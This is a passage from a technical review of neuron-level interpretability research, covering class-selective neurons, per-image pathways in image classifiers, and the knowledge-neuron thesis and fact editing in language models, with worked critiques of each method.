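The case studies move to networks that other people had trained for ordinary use, whose mechanisms nobody knows beforehand. In Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, Vu and colleagues single out neuron 322 for goldfish and neuron 305 for bees. In their examples, some images with the same predicted label share distinctive activation patterns that others lack.

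For Inception-v3, NeuCEPT sets the precision at 0.6, so on average up to 40% of the selected neurons may be false discoveries. That may be acceptable for a set used only to supply activations for clustering, but it gives little support to a claim about any single neuron, because the guarantee applies only to the set as a whole. Single neurons are also hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a later study co-authored by Thai, gives this as a reason to analyse groups of neurons instead.

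The medical example, which matters more in practice, uses CheXNet, a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of its 2,978 predictions of pneumonia, 60.6% were correct, a figure known in medicine as precision. With its own selection precision again set to 0.6, NeuCEPT separated a subgroup in which 91.3% of the predictions were correct from one of 150 predictions in which only 36.7% were. The low figure is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is 24 percentage points below the overall rate and the standard error for a random sample of 150 would be about 4 points.

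A hospital could use this difference in precision without knowing its cause, by sending positive results from the low-precision subgroup to a radiologist first, provided that the difference held up on new patients. The result is weaker as evidence about mechanism. Vu and colleagues observed in CheXNet's own heatmaps that false positives generally relied on features outside the lungs, which fits a separate and unreliable route. But the subgroup's X-rays might just be harder to read, and the network might process them in the same way as the others but get them wrong more often. Masking the area outside the lungs would help distinguish these explanations. If the subgroup has its own route through that area, its pneumonia scores should fall much more than those of the other X-rays.

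## Class-selective neurons and per-image paths in image classifiers

NeuCEPT looks for neurons that separate inputs with the same label. An older and simpler approach looks for neurons that separate one label from all the others, such as a neuron that fires for goldfish and little else. People often interpret such a neuron as the network's goldfish detector. Between 2018 and 2020, several experiments tested whether classifiers depend on these neurons, and the results at first seemed to conflict.

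### An index of class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, took a measure from neuroscience. For each class, compute the neuron's mean activation over the test images. Let $\mu_{max}$ be the largest of these means and $\mu_{-max}$ the mean activation across the other classes. The class selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

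For a ReLU neuron, the index is 0 if the mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron fires for only one class. A neuron that averages 1 on goldfish and 0.25 on everything else has an index of (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

Because the index compares classes, it screens out neurons that fire on every picture, which a ranking by mean activation might put near the top. But it can't detect when images of the same class take different paths through the network. Suppose one neuron fires on all goldfish photographs and another only on the 40% that show a bowl, and neither fires on any other class. Both have an index of 1, because the second neuron's smaller mean cancels out of the fraction.

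### Removing selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers depend most on their class-selective neurons. They set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the test loss (the network's error on new images) rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which explain networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

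Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same small overall effects but also looked at each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a filter that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

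When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops, so a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365 = 0.06 points. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, which is only 0.14 points overall. Small gains in other classes also offset some of these losses. Averaging over classes therefore obscures neurons that matter to one class, just as averaging over the images in one class obscures neurons that matter to one route.

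In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the filters. The largest of 365 class differences will be well above zero partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which they rotated the layer's activations at random and removed single directions of the rotated space. Removing these directions reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing filters did.

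The damage to the most affected class also tended to be greater for more selective filters. Selectivity predicted less well which class that would be. A simple classifier given each filter's selectivity for every class picked the right one 38% of the time on networks it hadn't been trained on, which is far better than chance with 365 classes but still wrong more often than right.

### Training networks to be less selective

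Single-neuron ablation has two weaknesses here. If several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them does little. And ablation tests only a network that learned to work with the neuron in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity index to the training loss:

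$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the index averaged over the filters in each layer, then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Penalizing selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity was about a third of its usual level and accuracy was no different from the ordinary network's. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

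The penalty could simply move selectivity from single filters to combinations of filters. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Class information may therefore have remained available in combinations of filters close to the output.

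The experiment shows that a network can classify well with far less selectivity than it would normally learn. Selective filters can still matter in a network trained the usual way, as the bed filter does. Timing may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the early epochs (passes through the training data).

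### Classical, jazz and 26 neurons

Researchers still select neurons by class and then ablate them. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, did this in an audio transformer that had learned from unlabelled sound. They used firing frequency in place of mean activation. Let $P^{(c)}$ be a neuron's firing frequency on the clips in class $c$, and divide each $P^{(c)}$ by the sum over classes to get $\tilde P^{(c)}$. The score is the entropy

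$$-\sum_c \tilde P^{(c)} \log \tilde P^{(c)}$$

Low entropy means the neuron fires mainly for a few classes. With ten music genres, a neuron that fires equally often for two of them and never for the rest scores 0.69, and one that fires equally often for all ten scores 2.30. From the neurons with the lowest entropy, they kept those that fired on the largest share of a class's clips, which favours neurons common to the whole class over neurons that fire for only some of its clips.

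Of the model's 36,864 neurons, 26 were selected for both "classical" and "jazz". The classifier identified both genres with 100% accuracy before any neurons were ablated. Setting the 26 shared neurons to zero improved accuracy on "country" and "pop", and Kawamura and colleagues report no loss for classical or jazz. Zeroing 26 random neurons changed nothing. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too heavily on the shared neurons and so misclassified other genres.

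They take this to confirm that class-specific neurons contribute to classification. The neurons do affect the classifier, but this test doesn't show that it needs them to recognise classical or jazz. Accuracy for a class can also stay at 100% while the scores for the correct genre drop a long way. Reporting the change in those scores would have shown whether they did. A second test supports their conclusion better. On recordings of acted speech, zeroing 22 neurons shared by "anger" and "happiness" lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Zeroing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

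### Pruning a network around one image

Other methods avoid class averages by treating each image separately. In 2018, Yulong Wang and colleagues proposed critical data routing paths, which come from pruning the network for a single image. The method gives each neuron a gate $\lambda_j \ge 0$ that multiplies its activation, then adjusts the gates by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x;\ \lambda \odot a)\big) + \gamma \sum_j \lambda_j$$

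where $\Phi(x)$ is the network's output and $\Phi(x; \lambda \odot a)$ is its output with the gates in place. The first term penalises any change in the output, and the second pushes gates towards zero. The neurons whose gates stay open form the path. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the method could close about 87% of the gates and keep the prediction.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that a path can satisfy this objective without being the one the network used. A small example shows how. Two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both have activation 1 on some image. They feed two neurons in the next layer, and the output is the sum of those:

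$$u = h_2, \qquad v = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2h_2), \qquad y = u + v$$

On this image $u$ is 1, $v$ is 0 and the output is 1. The network used $h_2$ and $u$, and removing $h_1$ would change nothing. But if we remove $h_2$, then $u$ drops to 0, $v$ rises to 1 and the output is still 1. A pruning search could therefore return $h_1$ and $v$ as the path. That pair reproduces the output exactly and is as small as the correct pair, although $v$ was inactive in the full network.

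To test how far pruning could stray from the neurons a network originally used, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad algorithm that repeatedly removed the least important neuron that was still active. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 images and stopped when 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of those had been inactive in the original network. With the gating method, the figure was about 8% when the gates started at 1, but with random starting values the selected neurons matched the originally active ones less closely. So the original 2018 paths were probably close to what the network used, but this depended on the gates' starting value, and the objective didn't guarantee it.

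The result also limits what sufficiency tests can show. If a small set of neurons reproduces the output after an analyst silences the rest, those neurons may be doing something they didn't do in the full network. Comparing each remaining neuron's activation before and after pruning would reveal the change.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend ranking neurons by gradient times activation or integrated gradients on the unpruned network instead. With a baseline of zero, both scores are zero for an inactive neuron, so neither would select $v$.

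Some methods with similar names pool images by class from the start. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) multiplied each filter's mean activation on a class by a gradient score and kept the top 10% of filters in the last six convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, the pruned networks accepted 98.6% of images of their own class and 11.0% of the others. At those rates, with ten equally common classes, about half of the accepted images would belong to another class.

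### Horses recognised by a source tag

SpRAy, which clusters LRP heatmaps, also keeps each image's scores separate until it has grouped similar images. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The best-known result concerns a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that isn't a neural network. Its heatmaps for horses fell into four clusters:

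- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- a source tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source, and nobody had noticed that the tags distinguished horse pictures from the others. Averaging the heatmaps would have mixed the tag with the evidence from the other horse pictures. However, the clusters don't correspond exactly to strategies. Two of the four clusters involve the same tag and were probably separated because a picture's shape changes where the tag falls in the heatmap.

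Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the clusters alone because they show that the tag itself changes the prediction.

A neural network fine-tuned on similar photographs did not rely on the tag but used a different shortcut. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, and one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps concentrated on it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. These results show which parts of a picture matter,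 but not which hidden neurons process them.

### One neuron in every layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, do name neurons. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. For each image, the method picks one MLP neuron in the first layer, then adds one from each later layer, choosing whichever gives the set the highest joint attribution score:

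$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n \bar w_n\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w_n$ is the activation of the chosen neuron in layer $n$, and $F$ is the probability of the image's correct class as the chosen activations rise together from zero.

Oddly, the formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of *all* the chosen neurons, whereas ordinary integrated gradients uses only the neuron's own. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1 and constant gradients 0 and 2, removing both lowers the output by $3 \times 0 + 1 \times 2 = 2$, but their joint score is $(3+1) \times (0+2) = 8$. The second neuron alone would score 2, so adding a highly active neuron with no effect on the output quadruples the score.

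The ablation results hold whether or not the formula is right. In a 12-layer vision transformer, zeroing the 12 chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.40 points, while zeroing the most active neuron in each layer raised it by 0.07. In a model of the same size that had first learned to fill in hidden patches, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 26.50 points and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by 2.80. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised accuracy by 2.04 points in the first model and 7.28 in the second. Those gains are partly due to the method using the correct label to choose neurons, which the activation baseline doesn't do.

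To describe a class, Wang and colleagues count how often each neuron appears in the paths of its 50 images and join the most frequent neuron in each layer with a line. Counting layer by layer discards the information about which neurons occurred together. Suppose the 50 images took these routes through two layers:

| Images | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $p$ | $s$ |
| 15 | $p$ | $t$ |
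| 20 | $q$ | $r$ |

The most frequent neurons are $p$, with 30 images, and $r$, with 20. The line joins $p$ to $r$, a path that no image took. Two classes could also have identical counts but completely different paths, and the similarity measure that Wang and colleagues apply to these counts would treat the classes as the same.

They also used the pooled counts for pruning. For each class, they found the five most frequent neurons per layer from 40 images, zeroed all the other MLP neurons and tested the network on the remaining ten images. Accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they chose neurons by activation, so most of the advantage over choosing by activation had disappeared. It is also hard to tell from these figures how well the network recognised the images, because the neurons they kept depended on each test image's true class, which gave the network information about the answer.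 Testing goldfish images with the neurons chosen for another class would show how much this information affected the results.

A set with one neuron per layer also isn't evidence that each neuron feeds the next, particularly as transformers let information skip a layer's MLP. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score the connections themselves. They multiply the derivatives along a full chain of neurons $i_0, \dots, i_L$ from input to output and integrate as the input moves from its baseline to its actual value:

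$$C_{i_0 \dots i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_{i_L}}{\partial A_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_{i_1}}{\partial A_{i_0}}\, \frac{\partial A_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

A neuron's conductance is the sum of the contributions of all paths through it, so it can be near zero because the paths are weak or because strong paths cancel. In a digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was very active on pictures of 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths included large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. However, Liu and colleagues summed each path's contribution over many images, which could also hide a path whose effect changes sign between images.

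### Paths made of clusters

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) represents an image more coarsely, by its sequence of activation clusters. A path such as 4→0→0→2 describes the state of four whole layers.

In one test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network on pictures of cats and dogs, usually putting a red patch on the cats and a blue patch on the dogs. Accuracy was 96.5% with these patches and 54% with randomised colours, so the network depended almost entirely on the patch. On one path, 4,576 of 4,578 images had a blue patch, and on another, 4,567 of 4,572 had a red one. A third path held 847 images with patches of many colours, about half of them cats. The cats were therefore on two main paths, one for those with the red patch and another for those without it.

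The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. In a network that classified hair colour, three paths led to "blond". One contained mostly dark-blond women against warm backgrounds, and another contained platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds. These two paths differed only in the first layer examined, where clusters could separate warm pictures from high-contrast ones even if the background had no effect on the answer. The warm path also included several brown-haired people whom the network had called blond, which suggests that the background did have an effect. Replacing the backgrounds would test this, as cutting out the tag did for the horses. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the method as correlational.

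They also measured how well a separate classifier could predict the network's answers from the paths. The classifier matched 71% of the answers using only the last layer's clusters, 81% using all the layers and about 90% with more clusters in the last layer. They call this faithfulness, but they did not intervene on the network, so it measures only how much information the paths retain about the network's answers.

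If the analyst counted complete paths, pooling by class would do less harm here than with single neurons, because each count would preserve the combination of clusters. Counting clusters layer by layer would merge the two blond paths into one that ended in 0→0→2 and began with whichever first cluster was more common. But a short list of complete paths can still leave out many images. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler found 28,712 distinct paths through four layers, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images. A path also doesn't show which neurons to ablate, because each cluster summarises the activations of a whole layer.

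## Knowledge neurons in language models

Language models can complete "The capital of Ireland is" without looking anything up, so their weights must somehow encode the answer. In 2021, researchers at Peking University and Microsoft proposed that a few MLP neurons express each such fact, and called them knowledge neurons. If so, people might be able to correct or delete a fact by changing only those neurons.

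The term "knowledge neuron" suggests that the neuron stores a fact, which is a stronger claim than that it influences the model's answer. A neuron influences the answer if changing the neuron changes the answer. It stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland only if its weights hold the link between the two. A neuron that raises the probability of the word "the" influences the answer for every capital without storing any of these facts, because "the" competes with the city's name.

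### How the search works

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They tested it on 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", with an average of almost nine phrasings per relation. The search for one fact has three steps:

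1. For each phrasing, score the MLP neurons at the position of the blank by integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline and the probability of the correct answer as the output.
2. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score for that phrasing.
3. Of these, keep the neurons that appear for a large enough share of the phrasings. The share starts at 70% and moves in steps of five points until the facts in a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

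The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but its third step guarantees a number of about that size, so we can learn little from it about how knowledge is distributed in BERT.

The third step is meant to remove false positives. Dai and colleagues reasoned that a neuron responding to syntax or to a particular word would matter only for some phrasings, while a neuron expressing the fact would matter for all of them. But the step can also discard neurons that express the fact. Suppose BERT recalls a capital through neuron A for five of nine phrasings and through neuron B for the other four. Neither neuron reaches the 70% threshold, so the search drops both. The step can also keep neurons that aren't specific to the fact, since a neuron that raises the probability of any city name would pass.

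### What the score measures

Dai and colleagues define a neuron's score by raising its activation from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ while keeping the rest of its layer fixed. The score then equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, where $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $w$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the general rule that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable, that variable's attribution is the whole difference in output. Computing the score exactly would therefore take one extra forward pass per neuron, instead of the 20 gradients used to approximate it.

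Judging by the running time, the code most likely scaled all the neurons in a layer together instead of varying each one separately. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Varying each neuron separately would have taken 9 × 20 × 36,864 gradients, or about 6.6 million, which is about half a million per second. Scaling whole layers would have taken 9 × 20 × 12 = 2,160 gradients, which is realistic for the hardware.

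The two versions can give very different scores. Take two neurons, $a$ and $b$, that both have activation 1. If the output is $\min(a+b,\,1)$, the written formula gives each neuron a score of 0, because zeroing either one changes nothing, but scaling them together gives each 0.5. If the output is $ab$, zeroing either one removes the whole output, so the written formula gives each a score of 1, and scaling them together still gives 0.5. Whole-layer scaling can therefore find neurons that duplicate each other, which the written formula would miss. But a neuron's score under whole-layer scaling may differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron, and only the sum of the layer's scores equals the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

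### Suppressing, doubling and rewriting the neurons

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues ran the same search with raw activation as the score, zeroing the neurons it found lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%. An open-source reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, gave broadly similar results on a slightly different version of BERT, although zeroing neurons affected unrelated facts a little more.

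These percentages are relative changes. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, and the answer could still be the model's first choice. The search selects neurons whose removal should lower the answer's probability, so the fall is partly a result of how the neurons were chosen.

The overlap between facts is better evidence that the neurons are specific. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When neurons were scored by activation instead, the figures were 2.85 and 1.92, so activation mostly selected neurons that are active on every prompt.

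Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on text from the web. Mean activation was 0.485 on texts containing both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts containing only the subject, with random words masked. This fits the idea that the neurons respond to the fact. However, the two sets of texts differ in the kind of word BERT must fill in, so a neuron that helps produce "Dublin" in any context could show the same pattern.

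Their editing experiments changed the weights. To replace the answer $t$ with $t'$, they changed the output vectors $v_i$ of about four neurons:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \mathbf t + 8\,\mathbf t'$$

where $\mathbf t$ and $\mathbf t'$ are the model's embeddings of the two words. The new answer became BERT's first choice for 34.4% of facts, compared with 0.0% when they edited the same number of random neurons.

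This doesn't show that those vectors held the old answer. The edit adds the new answer to the neuron's output eight times as strongly as it subtracts the old one, so it should work on many neurons that fire strongly at the blank, whatever they did before. Random neurons are a weak control here too, because the edit adds almost nothing through a neuron that barely fires.

To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues set to zero the vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts. They measured the effect by perplexity, which for one-word answers is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the correct words.

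| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The effect is clearly selective, but "erasing" is too strong a word for it. The typical probability BERT gave to a correct birthplace was low to begin with, at 1 in 1,450, and fell by about half, to 1 in 2,996. For citizenship, it fell only from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. A forum post, also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, described erasure as the result with the most concrete safety applications, if it could be scaled up to remove all the relevant knowledge.

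### The same search finds grammar neurons

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the search to grammar instead of facts. It uses 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a determiner such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. It takes 283 combinations of determiner and noun from these pairs and puts each one into all 1,000 sentences to get varied prompts.

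In BERT, one neuron appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Neither appeared for the opposite grammatical number. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which goes with plural nouns more often than singular ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, which they distinguish from knowledge.

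A network could have neurons for grammar and neurons for facts, so finding the first kind doesn't rule out the second. But the result shows that the third step of the search can't distinguish the two kinds, because it keeps neurons for whatever the prompts have in common. These prompts shared grammatical number, and Dai and colleagues would have counted neurons for it as false positives. Prompts about Ireland's capital share the fact, but they also share the answer word and the need for a city name.

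The interventions were also weaker than the changes in probability suggest. In one example, "this" became about four times as likely and "these" less than half as likely, which shifts their ratio by a factor of about nine. If the right word starts out a hundred times as likely as the wrong one, it will still be the more likely word after such a shift. Across the grammatical tests that Niu and colleagues report in detail, suppression reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

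### Where a fact is and where editing works

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a more successful editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes the weights of a single MLP layer. They chose the layer using causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores one internal state at a time to find the states that bring the answer back. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts, whereas Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in the top layers.

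The groups may disagree partly because they examined different positions in the sentence. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so they couldn't have found neurons that add information about Ireland at the word "Ireland". According to later studies of GPT-style models, much of the recall happens at that position.

Hase and colleagues then asked in 2023 whether causal tracing finds the best places to edit. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises their result: editing can succeed at particular locations, but the most effective ones often differ from those that localisation methods identify.

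Successfully editing a fact by changing knowledge neurons, or any other part of a model, shows that the edited part can affect the answer, but it is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Suppose layer 5 adds one unit of "Paris" to the model's state and layer 8 normally adds nothing relevant. Editing layer 8 to add three units of "Rome" will change the answer to Rome, although layer 8 never contained the original fact.

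Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME changes a fact or only how the model completes a particular sentence. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". On two sets of country-capital facts, ROME edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on the original wording but only 24% to 25% of the time on the reversed wording. Edits to a person's field of work carried over to the matching occupation, such as "linguist" for "linguistics", 52% of the time.

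The reversal test may be too strict as a test of location. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer that B is A. If a model learns the two directions separately, an edit could be made in the right place for one and leave the other unchanged. The synonym test doesn't have this problem.

### Neurons that change with the wording

If a few neurons store a fact, the search should find roughly the same ones however the question is worded. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each fact, it took the neurons found for at least one phrasing and calculated the share found for more than one. If three phrasings give the sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}, only A repeats, so the share is 1/4.

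They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. Under all three localisation methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. Even the consistent facts had low scores. With Dai and colleagues' method, they averaged 0.16 in Llama 3, so 84% of the neurons appeared for only one phrasing.

The cut-off for inclusion could cause some of this disagreement. A neuron that scores 21% of the maximum on one phrasing and 19% on another would count as found once and missed once. But Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons, and those results are harder to explain as noise. These are the figures for Llama 3, where higher scores are better in the first three columns of numbers:

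| Facts | Neurons erased | Same phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated queries | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One phrasing's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One phrasing's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | All phrasings' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | All phrasings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons found with one phrasing hardly affected the model's answers to other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing did affect them, but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and damaged its answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* reaches a similar conclusion about the format of the task.

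*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes how different sets of neurons can store the same fact while each also helps to store other facts. The group calls these sets degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that do the same job. If either set is enough on its own, removing one at a time would make both look unimportant. The same risk arises with neurons for refusal.

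### A test on GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. He had already picked out 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons that seemed to control how it adjusts the model's prediction. Several of the 27 push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in".

He scored the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the group of 27. A random choice would include 20 × 27/3,072 = 0.18, so the overlap was about 41 times chance (the paper gives 36.5). Eight of the neurons each appeared for between 16 and 19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter", which shouldn't happen if the neurons stored separate facts.

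Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts (by up to 24.3 points), hardly changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh argues that attention has already brought the answer to this point and that the neurons suppress it in favour of common words. He concludes that they route information rather than store it.

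Dai and colleagues found the opposite effect, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

- **The model.** BERT fills in a blank with words on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts the next word from the left. "The capital of France is" could continue with "the" or "a", so neurons that favour these words compete with "Paris".
- **The layer.** Dai and colleagues searched all 12 layers of BERT. Balogh tested only the last layer of GPT-2, and he accepts earlier evidence that MLPs in the middle layers promote correct answers.
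- **The selection.** Dai and colleagues zeroed about four neurons per fact that had passed the test across phrasings. Balogh zeroed the top 20 for a single prompt.

Joint removal matters because effects don't always add up. Suppose an answer's score is

$$y = 1 - (a-b)^2 - 0.1(a+b)$$

and both neurons have activation 1. The score is 0.8. Removing either neuron lowers it to −0.1, because the other's push is then unopposed, but removing both raises it to 1. Two neurons can therefore both look helpful on their own and still hold the answer back together. A ranking by the size of the scores, ignoring their sign, would also bring in neurons that work against the answer.

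Twenty prompts are enough to establish the direction of the effect on questions like these, since 17 or more rises out of 20 would happen about 0.13% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. But 20 prompts are too few to estimate how common the effect is across facts. Even if the prompts were a random sample, a neuron that appears for 16 of the 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

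More prompts wouldn't settle whether the layer stores facts, though. On average, 12.7 of the top 20 neurons were outside the routing group, and some of those might be specific to a fact. Zeroing the two groups separately would show whether they have opposite effects. It would also help to know whether zeroing them raised wrong answers, such as "Berlin" for France, as much as the right one. If it did, the neurons probably affect how readily GPT-2 names any city.

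Balogh tried to transfer a fact by copying the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another. The first country's capital never appeared in five attempts, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 points. He treats this as an illustration because he tested so few pairs of prompts.

### Neurons for a relation

Some neurons may respond to the relation in a question rather than to the whole fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, used activation statistics to look for such neurons in the Llama 2 models. They then deactivated these neurons and measured the effect on facts with the same relation and on facts with other relations.

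Deactivating more of a relation's neurons damaged the model's recall of more of its facts. But relations shared neurons, even when they had little in common, and some neurons worked across languages. Deactivating one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another. These results are evidence that the neurons influence a whole kind of question, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that facts with the same relation share some neurons.

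A relation can also be too broad a category. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) found no strong set of neurons for the relation between products and the companies that make them. When the researchers narrowed the relation to cars and their makers, ablation had a much stronger effect. They attribute the first result to the category mixing different things. The number of relevant neurons also varied between relations, and the results depended on which internal signal the researchers used to select them. Selecting the same number of neurons for every relation would therefore include irrelevant neurons for some relations and miss relevant ones for others.

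### More than one path to a fact

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at the level of layers. For 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they followed the model's internal representation of the subject, such as "Angela Merkel" in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

First, they found the earliest layer after which this representation needs no more processing. They copied the representation at one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, this point came after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

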